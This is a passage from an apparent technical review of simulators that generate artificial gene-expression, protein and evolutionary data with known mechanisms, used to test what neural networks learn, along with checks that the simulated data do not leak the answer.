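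The researcher can also simulate the same cell twice, once with the gene and once without, which is impossible in a laboratory. Sextro and colleagues reused the same random numbers in both runs, so the outcomes differed only because of the knockout. Training on these matched cells improved their neural network's predictions of how much each gene varies from cell to cell. The correlation between predicted and simulated variation reached about 0.8 within 50,000 training steps, whereas without matching it levelled off at about 0.6 even after 400,000. To draw conclusions about training on real screens, a researcher should train on unmatched cells, but can still use matched ones for scoring.

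The last step adds measurement noise. Sequencing captures only some of a cell's RNA, and dyngen imitates this by drawing a total number of molecules from a real dataset and sampling that many from the artificial cell. If the cell contains 100,000 molecules and the sample contains 5,000, a gene with 10 molecules in the cell will have an average of 0.5 in the sample, and about 61% of such cells will show a reading of zero. The researcher should save the exact values as well as the noisy ones. If a neural network trained on the noisy data fails, training another on the exact data will help show whether the noise caused the failure.

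### Feedback loops and cell types

SERGIO does not accept feedback loops, so when Sextro and colleagues drew a graph that contained them, they removed the weakest link from each loop. If every gene still had a regulator, they also removed all incoming links from a few genes, because SERGIO needs at least one gene without regulators (a "master regulator") to start from. The answer key must be the graph that remains after these cuts.

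Leaving out loops also removes one of the main ways that cells with the same genes become different. For example, two genes that repress each other can settle into either of two stable states. If each gene has a threshold of 10, an exponent of 2, and a maximum level of 30 when unrepressed, one settles at about 26 and the other at about 4. Noise or the starting levels determine which gene ends up higher. *GraphVelo allows for accurate inference of multimodal velocities and molecular mechanisms* uses a similar system, in which each gene also activates itself, to simulate 2,000 cells splitting into two groups.

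Users of dyngen build such behaviour from modules of genes. A chain of modules moves cells steadily from one state to the next, and if the last module represses the first, the cells cycle through the states repeatedly. Two modules that repress each other make the cells branch into two types.

In SERGIO, the user creates cell types by setting different production rates for the master regulators, and the rest of the gene network responds. One of its standard datasets, which Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used, has 1,200 genes and nine cell types with 300 cells each. In the answer key for SERGIO, cell type is therefore an outside setting that a neural network might represent as a hidden variable. Cell types in dyngen result from the gene network itself, so a neural network that had learned the mechanism should be able to predict when a perturbation will turn one type into another.

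A link can also have a large effect in one cell and almost none in another. Cannoodt and colleagues measure this effect by setting a regulator to zero and recalculating the target's output. In the earlier example, with regulators at 20 and 5 and either one sufficient, the output was 0.84. Without the first regulator it would be 0.2, and without the second it would be 0.8, so their effects in that cell are 0.64 and 0.04. If the gene needed both, removing either one would reduce the output from 0.16 to zero. Researchers can use these effects as a separate answer key for each cell, so that a neural network isn't penalized for ignoring a link where it has no effect.

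### Time courses and hidden regulators

Most single-cell datasets are snapshots of cells at unknown stages of a process. A generator can produce such snapshots or sample cells at known times. For a time course, dyngen divides the simulation into eight windows by default and takes an equal number of cells from each. Sequencing destroys cells, so data that resemble it require a separate simulated cell for each measurement, but the researcher can also give a neural network repeated measurements of one cell throughout the simulation.

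To create a hidden regulator, the researcher simulates a gene as usual and deletes its readings before training. Its links stay in the answer key only if the remaining data could reveal them. Some regulators are hidden even when the data include every gene. In dyngen, a gene first produces an unfinished RNA, which the cell edits and then translates into a protein that acts on other genes. A neural network that receives only RNA levels therefore has no measurements of the proteins that directly regulate each gene. SERGIO doesn't simulate proteins and uses the regulator's RNA level instead.

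Besides the gene network inside each cell, *scMultiSim* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates how open the DNA is around each gene, where each cell sits in the tissue, and the signals that cells send each other. These are other variables that a test could hide from the neural network. Cannoodt and colleagues, by contrast, assume that cells do not influence each other and that molecules are evenly mixed inside them. R-universe's guide to scMultiSim, *2. Simulating Multimodal Single-cell Datasets*, describes a simple setup. The user supplies a table listing the target, regulator and effect for each link in the gene network, and a tree showing how the cell types are related.

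### Choosing a generator

The right generator depends on the target and how large the artificial system needs to be. *scPRINT*, which presents a single-cell foundation model, puts BoolODE's limit at a few dozen genes with a couple of hundred links, and SERGIO's at about a thousand genes. In *SERGIO v2*, Dibaeinia reports that a newer version of SERGIO simulates essentially the same equations up to 100 times faster. Cannoodt and colleagues simulated 10,000 cells with 10,000 genes in about 19 minutes on a 16-core desktop processor.

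BoolODE's datasets may also vary too little from one to the next. *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* explains that BoolODE draws each rate from a normal distribution around a fixed value, with a standard deviation of at most 10% of that value. Training a neural network on many such datasets would expose it to different random draws of nearly the same chemistry.

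All these programs require the user to choose the equations, and a poor choice can give unrealistic cells. GRouNdGAN avoids this by learning the equations. The user supplies the graph and a real dataset, and the program trains a neural network to produce each target gene from its regulators, so that the artificial cells as a whole resemble the real ones. *GRouNdGAN* argues that rule-based simulators like BoolODE require extensive knowledge from the user. It also points out that some methods for inferring gene networks did best on BoolODE's data and among the worst on experimental data.

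GRouNdGAN guarantees which regulators feed into which targets, but the rule for each target is a trained neural network, so the researcher has to perturb the generator to find the sign and strength of a link. This makes GRouNdGAN a poor first choice for testing whether a neural network has learned a full rule.

CausalRegNet is a structural causal model in which the effects of a gene's regulators multiply, and it is designed for large perturbation experiments. The linear stochastic differential equations from the previous section remain the simplest option because a researcher can calculate the direct and total effects exactly.

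| Generator | What it specifies exactly | What it leaves out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear stochastic differential equations | The direction, sign and strength of every link, including loops | Saturation and cooperation between regulators | First tests, and tests of direct against total effects |
| CausalRegNet | A graph without loops, and multiplying effects | Loops and change over time | Large sets of perturbations |
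| SERGIO | Links, signs, strengths, thresholds and cell types | Loops, proteins and genes that need two regulators at once | Medium-sized gene networks with several cell types |
| BoolODE | A logical rule for each gene, including loops | Large gene networks | Tests of the full rule, and of branching between cell types |
| dyngen | The rate of every reaction, and each link's effect in each cell | Signals between cells and positions inside them | Time courses, hidden proteins and links that vary between cells |
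| scMultiSim | The gene network, the openness of DNA and signals between cells | Protein levels | Tests of hidden context and of cells in a tissue |
| GRouNdGAN | Which regulators control which targets | Readable rules, loops and links among the regulators | Data that must resemble a particular real dataset |

### Drawing a new gene network for every example

In the setup described so far, all the training data could come from one gene network. Because the mechanism never changes, a neural network trained this way can store what it learns about it in its parameters. If the researcher changes the gene network from one training example to the next, there is no single mechanism to store, and the neural network has to infer from each example which gene network produced it.

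In the single-cell version of MapPFN, each training example contains unperturbed cells from one artificial gene network and the results of eight knockouts. The neural network must generate the cells that would result from knocking out another gene. Once trained, it can make predictions for a new gene network from the examples in its input, without changing its weights.

Sextro and colleagues describe drawing a new gene network at every training step. But for the single-cell version, they simulated a set of 6,000 gene networks of 50 genes each and trained for 400,000 steps, so each network must have been used more than 60 times on average. The neural network could therefore have memorised some of them. Testing it on gene networks outside that set would help rule this out.

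The chemistry varied as well as the graph. Each network had its own interaction strengths, breakdown rates, Hill exponents (between 1.5 and 2.5) and noise levels. The simulated measurement process also varied, within limits that matched one common sequencing method.

A simpler test used 1,000 linear structural causal models with 20 variables each. MapPFN's predicted changes were on average 99% as large as the true ones, while those of two competing methods were only about a tenth as large. The size of a change doesn't show whether the right genes changed, but MapPFN did well on that too. On average, its prediction was closer to the correct result than to 99% of the other perturbations' true results.

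These scores measure predictions, so they don't show whether MapPFN represents the gene network it has supposedly inferred. Researchers could look for that representation in its internal activity, which has to differ from one gene network to the next. If it is there, a probe trained on some gene networks should be able to read the links of others from that activity.

Real screens can't easily replace this kind of training, because they contain many cells but few distinct gene networks. The cells in a laboratory cell line are clones and share one regulatory mechanism. Sextro and colleagues point out that the largest dataset so far contains 100 million cells from only 50 cell lines. Another million cells from one of those lines would help measure its gene network more precisely, but would add almost no information about how gene networks differ.

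### Whole-cell models

The most detailed generators simulate an entire bacterium, including its metabolism, DNA replication and division. Researchers write down the mechanisms in these whole-cell models themselves, whereas many of the "virtual cells" that Callahan, Beckwith and colleagues (2025) survey in *Virtual Cells as Causal World Models* are neural networks fitted to data.

The first whole-cell model, published in 2012, covers *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. It divides the cell's work into 28 processes, each with its own equations, and exchanges results between them every simulated second. Simulating one cell until it divided took roughly ten hours on a single processor core, about as long as the real bacterium takes. A model of *E. coli* followed in 2020 with 1,214 genes, a little over a quarter of the total. Later versions added growth rate control and the response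 of colonies to antibiotics.

Another group models JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to 493 genes. Its simulation also tracks where molecules are in the cell. A 2022 version covered the first 20 minutes of the roughly 105-minute cell cycle. A more recent version follows the cell until it divides, but simulating each cell takes days of computing.

Nobody has measured all the rates these models need, so the researchers took some from related organisms and adjusted others until the simulated cell grew at a realistic speed. These guesses matter less for testing a neural network than for predicting a real bacterium's behaviour, because a guessed rate is still the true rate inside the simulation.

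Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Simulating 10,000 cells of *M. genitalium* at ten hours each would take 100,000 hours on one core, whereas the dyngen run with 10,000 cells took the equivalent of about five hours. The answer key is also harder to write, because the causal links are scattered across the equations of many processes. A researcher would probably have to pick a few variables and perturb the simulation to establish how they affect each other. A whole-cell model also describes one organism, so unless the researcher rewires it, it has the same shortage of distinct gene networks as a real screen.

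Researchers have trained machine-learning systems to imitate the *E. coli* model, mainly to test many possible genomes without running the full simulation each time. That purpose requires only accurate outputs, and it is unclear whether anyone has examined the internal representations of a neural network trained on whole-cell data.

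## Generating proteins and evolving lineages

Generators of artificial cells produce tables of gene activity, but many neural networks in biology train on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. The mechanism behind a set of protein sequences is whatever caused those sequences to exist rather than others. Each protein had to fold and function, and it inherited most of its sequence from an ancestor. A generator therefore needs rules for which sequences work and, to produce realistic data, rules for how sequences descend from each other.

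### Lattice proteins

Nobody can list every shape a real protein might take, so nobody can calculate exactly how likely a sequence is to fold into one of them. Lattice proteins avoid this problem by confining the chain to a grid. The standard version has 27 amino acids, which fill a 3 by 3 by 3 grid. The chain can fill the grid in only 103,406 ways, not counting symmetrical copies.

Two amino acids are in contact if they are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The grid has 54 pairs of neighbouring points and the chain itself takes up 26 of them, so every shape has 28 contacts. The program looks up an energy for each contact in a table that covers all pairs of amino acids. Adding up the 28 values gives E, the energy of the sequence in that shape. The probability that the sequence folds into shape S is:

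P(S) = e^(−E(S)) / (sum of e^(−E) over all shapes)

A good sequence has a low energy in the chosen shape and high energies in all the others. If there is only one other shape, with an energy 5 units higher, the sequence folds correctly with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. If there are 100 other shapes with that higher energy, the probability drops to about 60%.

For *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design with exactly solvable models* (2016), Jacquin, Gilson and colleagues generated 50,000 sequences for each of four protein shapes. Their program changes one amino acid at a time. It accepts any change that makes correct folding more likely, and sometimes one that makes it slightly less likely. It accepts a drop in probability from 0.999 to 0.998 about 37% of the time, but a drop from 0.999 to 0.989 only about once in 23,000 attempts. The sequences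 they kept fold correctly with a probability of at least 0.995, measured against a representative set of 10,000 shapes.

### Potts models and epistasis

Jacquin and colleagues wanted to know whether the contacts could be recovered from the sequences alone. Biologists attempt this with real proteins by fitting a Potts model, which gives each sequence a statistical energy H:

H = −(sum of hᵢ(aᵢ) over all sites i) − (sum of Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs of sites i and j)

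Here aᵢ is the amino acid at site i. The site preference hᵢ measures how much site i favours each amino acid, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how much sites i and j favour each combination. The probability of a sequence is proportional to e^(−H), so higher preferences and couplings make it more likely.

Couplings produce epistasis, which means that the effect of a mutation depends on the amino acids at other sites. Suppose two sites can each hold a positive or a negative charge. Their coupling is 1 for opposite charges and −1 for equal charges, and neither site has a preference of its own. If the charges start out opposite, changing either one alone lowers the log probability by 2. Changing both leaves it the same, because the charges are still opposite, whereas additive effects would lower it by 4. This difference of 4 is the epistasis between the two mutations. Site preferences would cancel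 out of this calculation.

Fitting couplings also helps separate sites that touch from sites that are correlated only because both touch a third site. When Jacquin and colleagues ranked pairs of sites by mutual information, a measure of correlation, the top 28 pairs included 16 to 20 of the 28 true contacts, depending on the shape. Ranking by the size of the most carefully fitted couplings raised this to 24 or 25.

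Most of the missed contacts involved the site at the centre of the cube. To find out why, Jacquin and colleagues compared the couplings for each pair of sites with the energy table. A positive slope means that the sites favour amino acids that attract each other, and a negative slope means that they favour amino acids that repel each other. For one of the shapes, the average slopes were:

| Where the two sites touch | Average slope |
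|---|---|
| Only in the chosen shape | 2.8 |
| In the chosen shape and its closest competitor | 1.4 |
| Only in the closest competitor | −0.9 |

A contact that both shapes share does little to favour one over the other, so its coupling is weak. The central site's contacts are often of this kind. A contact that exists only in the competitor has a strong coupling of the opposite sign, because good sequences have to make that shape unfavourable. Ranking couplings by size alone can therefore place a contact found only in the competitor above a true one. Ranking by the slope put 27 true contacts in the top 28 for all four shapes, but this method has the advantage of using the true energy table.

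The answer key used to score a neural network trained on such sequences should include the competing shapes as well as the 28 contacts. Otherwise, the network will seem to have invented a relationship between two distant sites when it has correctly learned to avoid a competing shape. Two sites an even number of steps apart along the chain can't touch in any shape on the grid, so these pairs provide a check on noise.

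Recovering contacts doesn't guarantee that a fitted model can produce working proteins. Jacquin and colleagues drew new sequences from their most accurate Potts model, and most of the sequences folded correctly with high probability. Sequences drawn from a model of site preferences alone rarely did. A faster fitting method found between 22 and 25 contacts, about as many as the most accurate one, but its new sequences varied from folding very well to folding very poorly.

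### Reading a small neural network

In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018) used one of the same four shapes to check what a neural network had learned. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with two layers, on sequences that fold into that shape with a probability above 0.99. One layer holds the sequence, and each unit in the other layer, the hidden layer, adds up a weight for every amino acid in it. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a high probability to sequences like those in the data.

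Tubiana and colleagues compared four of the network's 100 hidden units with the known structure. One corresponds to the contact between sites 3 and 26. Its input is positive when the two sites have opposite charges and negative when both are hydrophobic (water-repelling), and either combination can form the contact. Two other units each cover three sites that form two overlapping contacts.

The fourth unit responds to several contacts between charged amino acids, but it also favours equal charges at sites 1 and 26. Those sites are far apart in the chosen shape but neighbours in a competing shape, where equal charges would repel each other. In a real protein, a researcher might have dismissed this preference as noise or made up a function for it.

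Tubiana and colleagues also intervened on the network by fixing the activity of the two units that cover three sites. They had the network generate sequences and calculated exactly how well these would fold. The sequences folded well, even when they combined features that never occurred together in the training data. The two units therefore control properties of the generated proteins without preventing them from folding well.

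The four units are evidence that some of the 100 hidden units match the known structure, but they don't establish how many do. A broader test used the whole network to estimate the epistasis between every pair of sites, and these estimates predicted contacts about as well as the best existing methods. The network was easy to interpret partly because its training included a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. When Tubiana and colleagues removed this penalty for a real protein family, the weights spread across all the sites. A strong penalty made the weights much easier to interpret but slightly reduced accuracy.

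### Interactions among more than two sites

A Potts model contains only pairwise interactions, but three or more sites can also interact in ways that no sum of pairs captures. *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* (Sethi and Zhou, 2025) introduces the epistatic transformer, a neural network that limits how many sites can interact together. Comparing versions trained with different limits shows how much each increase improves the predictions.

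An ordinary transformer can't be limited to interactions among a set number of sites, because its nonlinear steps mix sites in groups of every size. Sethi and Zhou removed those steps from the internal layers. Each layer now multiplies information about one site by information about another, so the largest possible group doubles with every layer, from two sites with one layer to four with two. An S-shaped curve at the end handles effects that apply to the whole protein, such as a measurement reaching its maximum.

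Sethi and Zhou tested the design on an artificial landscape, a rule that assigns a value to every possible sequence. Each sequence had 13 sites with two options per site, which gives 8,192 sequences. The rule included interactions among up to eight sites. They trained the networks on 90% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much of the variation in the landscape each version should be able to explain.

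| Interactions allowed | Layers | Share of the true variation |
|---|---|---|
| None (sites act separately) | 0 | 10% |
| Up to two sites | 1 | 30% |
| Up to four sites | 2 | 70% |
| Up to eight sites | 3 | 100% |

The networks scored slightly below these figures on the test sequences. Sethi and Zhou also broke down the predictions by the number of interacting sites. The smaller networks' predictions contained no interactions above their limits, and those of the three-layer network closely matched the true proportions. The three-layer network learned the simple effects first and the larger interactions later, so stopping training early would have left it with a simpler mechanism than the true one.

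This test examines the function the network computes from sequence to value, but does not show how the network represents any particular interaction. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer called the simulated dataset small, and another thought the interpretability claim might be overstated because the interactions captured by attention remain opaque.

Sethi and Zhou also applied the method to ten datasets from real proteins. Interactions among three or more sites accounted for anywhere from almost none to about 60% of the variation due to epistasis. A Potts model could therefore be a reasonable generator for some proteins and too simple for others.

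NK landscapes let researchers vary this complexity directly. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed them to study how interactions between genes affect evolution. A sequence has N sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K others. The program fills a table with random contributions for every combination of these states, then calculates a sequence's fitness by looking up one value per site and averaging them.

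Suppose K is 1, and site 1's contribution depends on its own state and that of site 2. Switching site 1 on might raise its contribution from 0.2 to 0.6 when site 2 is off, but lower it from 0.7 to 0.1 when site 2 is on. With two options per site, each table has 2^(K+1) entries. A landscape with 13 sites and a K of 7 can have interactions among up to eight sites, as in the test above, and needs 13 tables of 256 entries.

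When K is 0, each site affects fitness independently, and single mutations that increase fitness always lead to the same best sequence. When K is 12, the maximum for 13 sites, the landscape has about 585 local peaks on average, which are sequences that no single mutation can improve. But at this maximum, changing one site replaces every site's contribution with a new random number, so knowing the fitness of one sequence doesn't help predict the fitness of another, and a neural network could only memorise the examples. A researcher should therefore increase K gradually and stop well short of the maximum.

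### Evolution as a generator

The lattice sequences were close to independent samples, because the program made 1,000 attempted changes between one saved sequence and the next. Real proteins in a family are relatives. To imitate this, a generator needs three parts:

- a tree, which records when each lineage split in two
- mutation, which proposes changes along each branch
- selection, which decides which changes survive

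A fixed Potts model can provide the selection. The program copies the ancestral sequence into both branches at every split and proposes random changes as it moves along each branch. It accepts every change that lowers the energy H, and accepts a change that raises H by 2 with probability e⁻², about 14%. Sgarbossa, Lupo and Bitbol (2022), in *Generative power of a protein language model trained on multiple sequence alignments*, point out that dividing the energy by a temperature adjusts the strength of selection. At a temperature of 0.33, one of the settings they used, the same change would have only a 0.2% chance of being accepted. Stronger selection also makes the sequences much less varied.

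The program can save every ancestor and every accepted mutation, a record that doesn't exist for any real protein family. The answer key consists of the tree and the couplings, which both produce correlations in the data.

Ancestry alone can create a perfect correlation between two sites that are not coupled. Suppose one ancestor has amino acids A and B at these sites, another has a and b, and each leaves 50 descendants in which neither site changes. The data then contain 50 sequences with AB, 50 with ab, and none with Ab or aB, so the amino acid at the second site can be predicted without error from the one at the first.

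Later mutations weaken the correlation but don't remove it. If 10% of the sequences in each group have changed at the first site, and an independent 10% at the second, the correlation is still 0.64 across all the data, though it is zero within each group. A neural network that used the first site to predict the second would be in the same position as the network that predicted gene C from gene B.

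The researcher can tell ancestry from coupling by rerunning evolution from the start with new random mutations. The same pairing will keep returning if the sites are coupled, but otherwise A will end up with B in some runs and with b in others. The researcher can also calculate whether changing A to a in one sequence shifts the energy of each option at the second site.

### Ancestry and coupling in MSA Transformer

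A study of MSA Transformer used both parts of the answer key. MSA Transformer is a neural network that takes in an alignment, a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each site, and is trained to fill in hidden amino acids. It has 100 million parameters and was pretrained on 26 million alignments. Some of its attention components compare sites along a row, and others compare proteins down a column.

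In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) first tested whether the column attention reflects how closely proteins are related. For each of 15 natural protein families, they trained a simple formula to predict the fraction of sites at which two proteins differ from the column attention alone. On proteins held back from training, the R² was above 0.84 in every family. A single formula trained on 12 families also captured the main pattern of differences in the other three. Replacing the network's weights with random ones made the predictions far worse, so most of the information came from pretraining.

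For each family, Lupo and colleagues then fitted a Potts model to the natural proteins and used it to generate artificial alignments, one set of independent sequences and another that evolved along a tree. They treated the pairs of sites with the strongest couplings in this model as the true contacts. They compared MSA Transformer with plmDCA, a standard method that fits a new Potts model to the generated sequences. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true contact above a randomly chosen non-contact pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

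| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences evolved along a tree |
|---|---|---|
| plmDCA | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Only ancestry differed between the two sets, and on average it reduced plmDCA's performance much more than MSA Transformer's. Results varied a lot between families, however. In one family, MSA Transformer dropped from 0.70 to 0.67, while in another both methods ended up at 0.54.

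The higher score of plmDCA on independent sequences is unsurprising because a Potts model had generated them. MSA Transformer had a different advantage, having already been trained on millions of natural proteins. Lupo and colleagues noticed that its predictions for the artificial alignments tended to shift towards the contacts of the real protein, including some that the fitted Potts model had partly lost. A network trained on outside data can therefore give answers that are correct for natural proteins but wrong for the model that generated the test sequences. Training a network from scratch on the artificial sequences would avoid this problem.

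Researchers studying real proteins often try to correct for ancestry by giving less weight to sequences with many close relatives. Jacquin and colleagues tried this on lattice proteins after biasing the samples towards one reference sequence. The correction worked well for moderate bias but failed when the bias was very strong, because too few distinct sequences remained.

### Neural networks trained on simulated evolution

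Two studies from 2026 trained neural networks on simulated evolution, but only one tests the learned representation. In *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry*, Lamanna, Mowlaei and colleagues (2026) fitted a Potts model to protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, and simulated sequences evolving along a random tree. They then trained two autoencoders, networks that compressed each sequence into five numbers and reconstructed it from them.

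The autoencoders differ mainly in how they measure distance between the compressed sequences. One uses Euclidean space, and the other uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. When trained on natural kinases, both generated new sequences that matched the real family's variety and patterns about equally well.

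Lamanna and colleagues used the representations to reconstruct the simulated tree. They built a tree from the distances between the compressed sequences and compared it with the true one. Their measure of how many branchings the two trees disagreed about ran from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst score. The hyperbolic version scored 0.54 and the Euclidean version 0.80. IQ-TREE, a standard program for inferring trees, scored 0.55. As with the transformers trained on orbits, the quality of the output did not indicate the quality of the representation.

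However, two features of the method helped the hyperbolic network. Its training explicitly rewarded distances that matched the differences between closely related sequences, and its final distances mixed in the raw differences between sequences. Mixing in the raw differences helped the Euclidean version much less. All the test sequences came from a single simulated tree, and Lamanna and colleagues caution that a better-tuned Euclidean network might do better. Their comparison is about the tree, so it doesn't show whether either representation contains the individual couplings.

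The other study, *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (Baron, Amin and Wilson, 2026), tests only predictions. Its networks train on simulated pairs of trees and sequences and learn to build a tree one step at a time. Because several trees may fit the same sequences, the networks produce a range of trees with appropriate probabilities.

For simple rules of evolution, existing methods can estimate those probabilities directly, so Baron and colleagues could compare the networks with a near-ideal observer. On datasets of up to 65 sequences, they report a much closer match than an earlier neural network achieved. Simulation also lets them include processes that the existing methods cannot handle, such as insertions and deletions, or mutation rates that depend on neighbouring letters. On such data, which are more realistic, the networks' trees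 were more accurate than IQ-TREE's. The same simulations would supply the correct answers for a test of whether the networks represent the rules of evolution.

### Digital organisms

In all these generators, the researcher defines in advance how good each sequence is. Experiments with digital organisms skip that step. In Avida, a widely used platform for these experiments, each organism is a short computer program that copies itself. Copying errors act as mutations, and the programs compete for space and processor time. The researcher can reward certain logical operations with extra processor time but doesn't specify which instructions should perform them.

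The computer can record every parent, offspring and mutation. A researcher can delete one instruction from an organism and run it again to see which abilities it loses, or delete two to measure epistasis. The researcher can also restart a population from an earlier moment with one mutation undone, to test whether later changes depended on it.

A researcher could use these records to compare a neural network's representation of a digital genome with the measured effect of each instruction. As with the microprocessor, the researcher would still have to work out how each evolved program works, so short programs with a single rewarded operation are the best place to start.

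## Checking that the simulation does not give the answer away

A neural network can score well on artificial data without learning the mechanism if the generator leaves clues in its output. Shared ancestry was one such clue in simulated protein families, and artificial gene networks contain others. A test can also fail because the data don't match the graph in the answer key, or because the conclusion is already built into the generator. Researchers can check for all these problems before training.

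### When variance reveals the causal order

Take a chain of three genes in which each gene's activity is twice that of the gene before it, plus independent noise with a variance of 1:

- X₁ = noise
- X₂ = 2X₁ + noise
- X₃ = 2X₂ + noise

Doubling a variable multiplies its variance by 4, and the noise adds 1, so the variances are 1, 5 and 21. Sorting the genes by variance gives their causal order. Predicting each gene from the ones before it then gives the links, because the best prediction of X₃ is 2X₂, with no contribution from X₁. This procedure finds the direction and strength of every link from unperturbed data, without any causal reasoning.

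Reisach and colleagues (2021) called this property varsortability and warned that it is common in the simulated data used to test causal discovery methods. They measured it as the share of directed paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. A score of 1, as in the chain above, means that sorting by variance gives the correct order, and 0.5 means that variance provides no information about the order.

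The clue exists only because the generator gives every gene the same amount of noise. The reverse chain fits the same data perfectly if X₃ has a noise variance of 21, X₂ is 0.48X₃ plus noise with a variance of 0.24, and X₁ is 0.4X₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.2. We have no reason to expect equal noise in real genes, so a method that relies on it may do well in simulations and fail on real cells.

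The usual remedy is to divide each gene's readings by their standard deviation, so that every gene has a variance of 1. Sorting by variance then reveals nothing, but other clues remain. Noise makes up less of each gene's variation further down the chain, so the correlation rises from 0.89 between X₁ and X₂ to 0.98 between X₂ and X₃. Genes further down also tend to be easier to predict from all the others. Reisach and colleagues later named this second clue R²-sortability, after the R² of those predictions.

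A researcher can weaken these clues by rescaling each gene to a variance of 1 inside the generator, before it acts on the next gene. The table shows the effect on the chain.

| Gene | Original variance | R² after ordinary rescaling | R² after rescaling inside the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X₂ | 5 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| X₃ | 21 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

After ordinary rescaling, sorting by R² still puts X₁ first, although it swaps the other two. In a chain of five genes, it would order nine of the ten pairs correctly. With rescaling inside the generator, the R² values are the same read from either end of the chain, so they no longer show which end is the start. More complicated graphs may still contain traces of the order.

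Such clues can make an interpretability tool's results misleading even when the neural network has learned nothing about direction. In the original chain, the best guess for X₂ is 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₃, which gives the cause and the effect equal weights. But some tools score an input by multiplying its weight by its typical size, so X₁ would score 0.4 and X₃ about 1.8, because X₃ varies more. In a longer chain, each gene's downstream neighbour would outscore its upstream one, which a researcher might mistake for evidence that the network represents direction.

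Variance can also affect comparisons between methods. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, simulated 25 genes with linear equations and equal noise, so genes without regulators have a variance of 1 and all the others have a higher variance. One of the six methods they tested, a simplified version of GES, uses variance to decide which genes could regulate which. On clean data, it scored 0.91 out of 1 for recovering directed links, while plain correlation scored 0.41. Correlation was bound to do badly because it has no direction, but some of the simplified GES's success may have come from the variances, and repeating the test on rescaled data would show how much.

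The same generator numbers its genes so that regulators always come before their targets, and low-numbered genes are the most likely regulators. Methods that ignore the numbering are unaffected, but a neural network trained on many such gene networks could learn that links run from left to right in the data table. Shuffling the columns separately for each gene network removes this clue.

### When the data do not obey the graph

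In the earlier chain X → Y → Z, X doesn't help predict Z once Y is known. This is a conditional independence, and data are Markov to a graph if they show every conditional independence the graph implies.

In October 2026, Samad and colleagues reported that SERGIO's output was not Markov to its own graph. They had used it to simulate 21 genes from the *E. coli* network involved in the SOS response, which repairs damaged DNA. When they simulated the same genes with CausalRegNet, all six of their independence tests agreed with the graph once they drew at least 20,000 cells. They used 100,000 cells for each gene network in their main experiments.

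The difference comes from how the two programs handle time. CausalRegNet draws each gene's level once, using the levels of its regulators in the same cell. SERGIO runs its equations until the system roughly settles and then takes a snapshot. A gene's level in that snapshot depends on its regulators' earlier levels, which can be only roughly inferred from their current ones.

The linear stochastic differential equations used earlier to separate direct from total effects have the same property. Suppose gene 1 acts on gene 2 with strength 2, gene 2 acts on gene 3 with strength 2, each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1, and all three receive equal noise. Once the system settles, the correlation is 0.58 between genes 1 and 2 and 0.77 between genes 2 and 3. The correlation between genes 1 and 3 is 0.33, but it would be 0.58 × 0.77, or 0.44, if the snapshot were Markov to the graph.

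Among cells with the same level of gene 2, genes 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.21 instead of zero. If gene 1 is unusually high for a given level of gene 2, gene 2 is probably still rising, so gene 3 still reflects gene 2's earlier, lower level.

The best guess for gene 3 in a snapshot is 1.5 times gene 2 minus 0.5 times gene 1. A network trained to fill in gene 3 should therefore give gene 1 a negative weight, which a researcher could mistake for a repressing link. The true mechanism has no such link, and raising gene 1 by hand would raise gene 3.

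The generator's list of links is still correct, so these snapshots remain suitable for tests that use perturbations, but not for a test that assumes a good predictor will ignore every gene without a direct link. Real cells also change over time, so their snapshots probably depart from the graph in a similar way. A generator whose snapshots match its graph perfectly may therefore be less realistic.

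Small departures are hard to detect without many cells. If the links in the example had a strength of 1 instead of 2, the leftover correlation would be only −0.04. Chance typically produces correlations of about 0.03 in 1,000 cells, but only 0.007 in 20,000. A generator that passes on a small sample may therefore fail on a larger one. The evidence against SERGIO is limited, since Samad and colleagues describe its failure on only one gene network and don't say how large the departures were.

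#### Links that cancel out

Samad and colleagues also encountered the opposite problem, where a link in the graph has no visible effect in the data. If all activating and repressing links have equal strength but opposite signs, a gene with the same number of each can receive no net input. Such genes are common in the *E. coli* network. Across the 35 gene networks they used, 14.2% of regulated genes had as many activators as repressors, counting a gene once for each network it appeared in. In a 26-gene network, they confirmed that this cancellation kept them from recovering one of the links between groups of genes.

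They fixed this by drawing the strength of each link at random between 1 and 3, which makes exact cancellation practically impossible. Near-cancellation can still happen. For example, an activator with a strength of 2 and a repressor with a strength of 1.9 would leave a net input of only 0.1 when both are at their average levels. In CausalRegNet's equations, the cancellation is complete only while the regulators rise and fall together, so perturbing one alone would reveal its link.

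#### Keeping the answer key consistent with the data

A mismatch can also arise when researchers take the answer key from somewhere other than the generator. Samad and colleagues took their graph from a database that had conflicting or missing evidence about the sign of 8.2% of the links, so they assigned those signs at random. The answer key for any borrowed graph should match what went into the generator, so here it should list the assigned signs.

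Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues deliberately departed from this rule in one experiment. They added feedback links to the generator but kept the original graph, which has no loops, as the answer key. This measures how well a method recovers the original links despite feedback. But a method that correctly detected a feedback link would be marked as having reversed the original one, so the score would be a misleading measure of whether a neural network had learned the whole mechanism.

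### When the generator contains the conclusion

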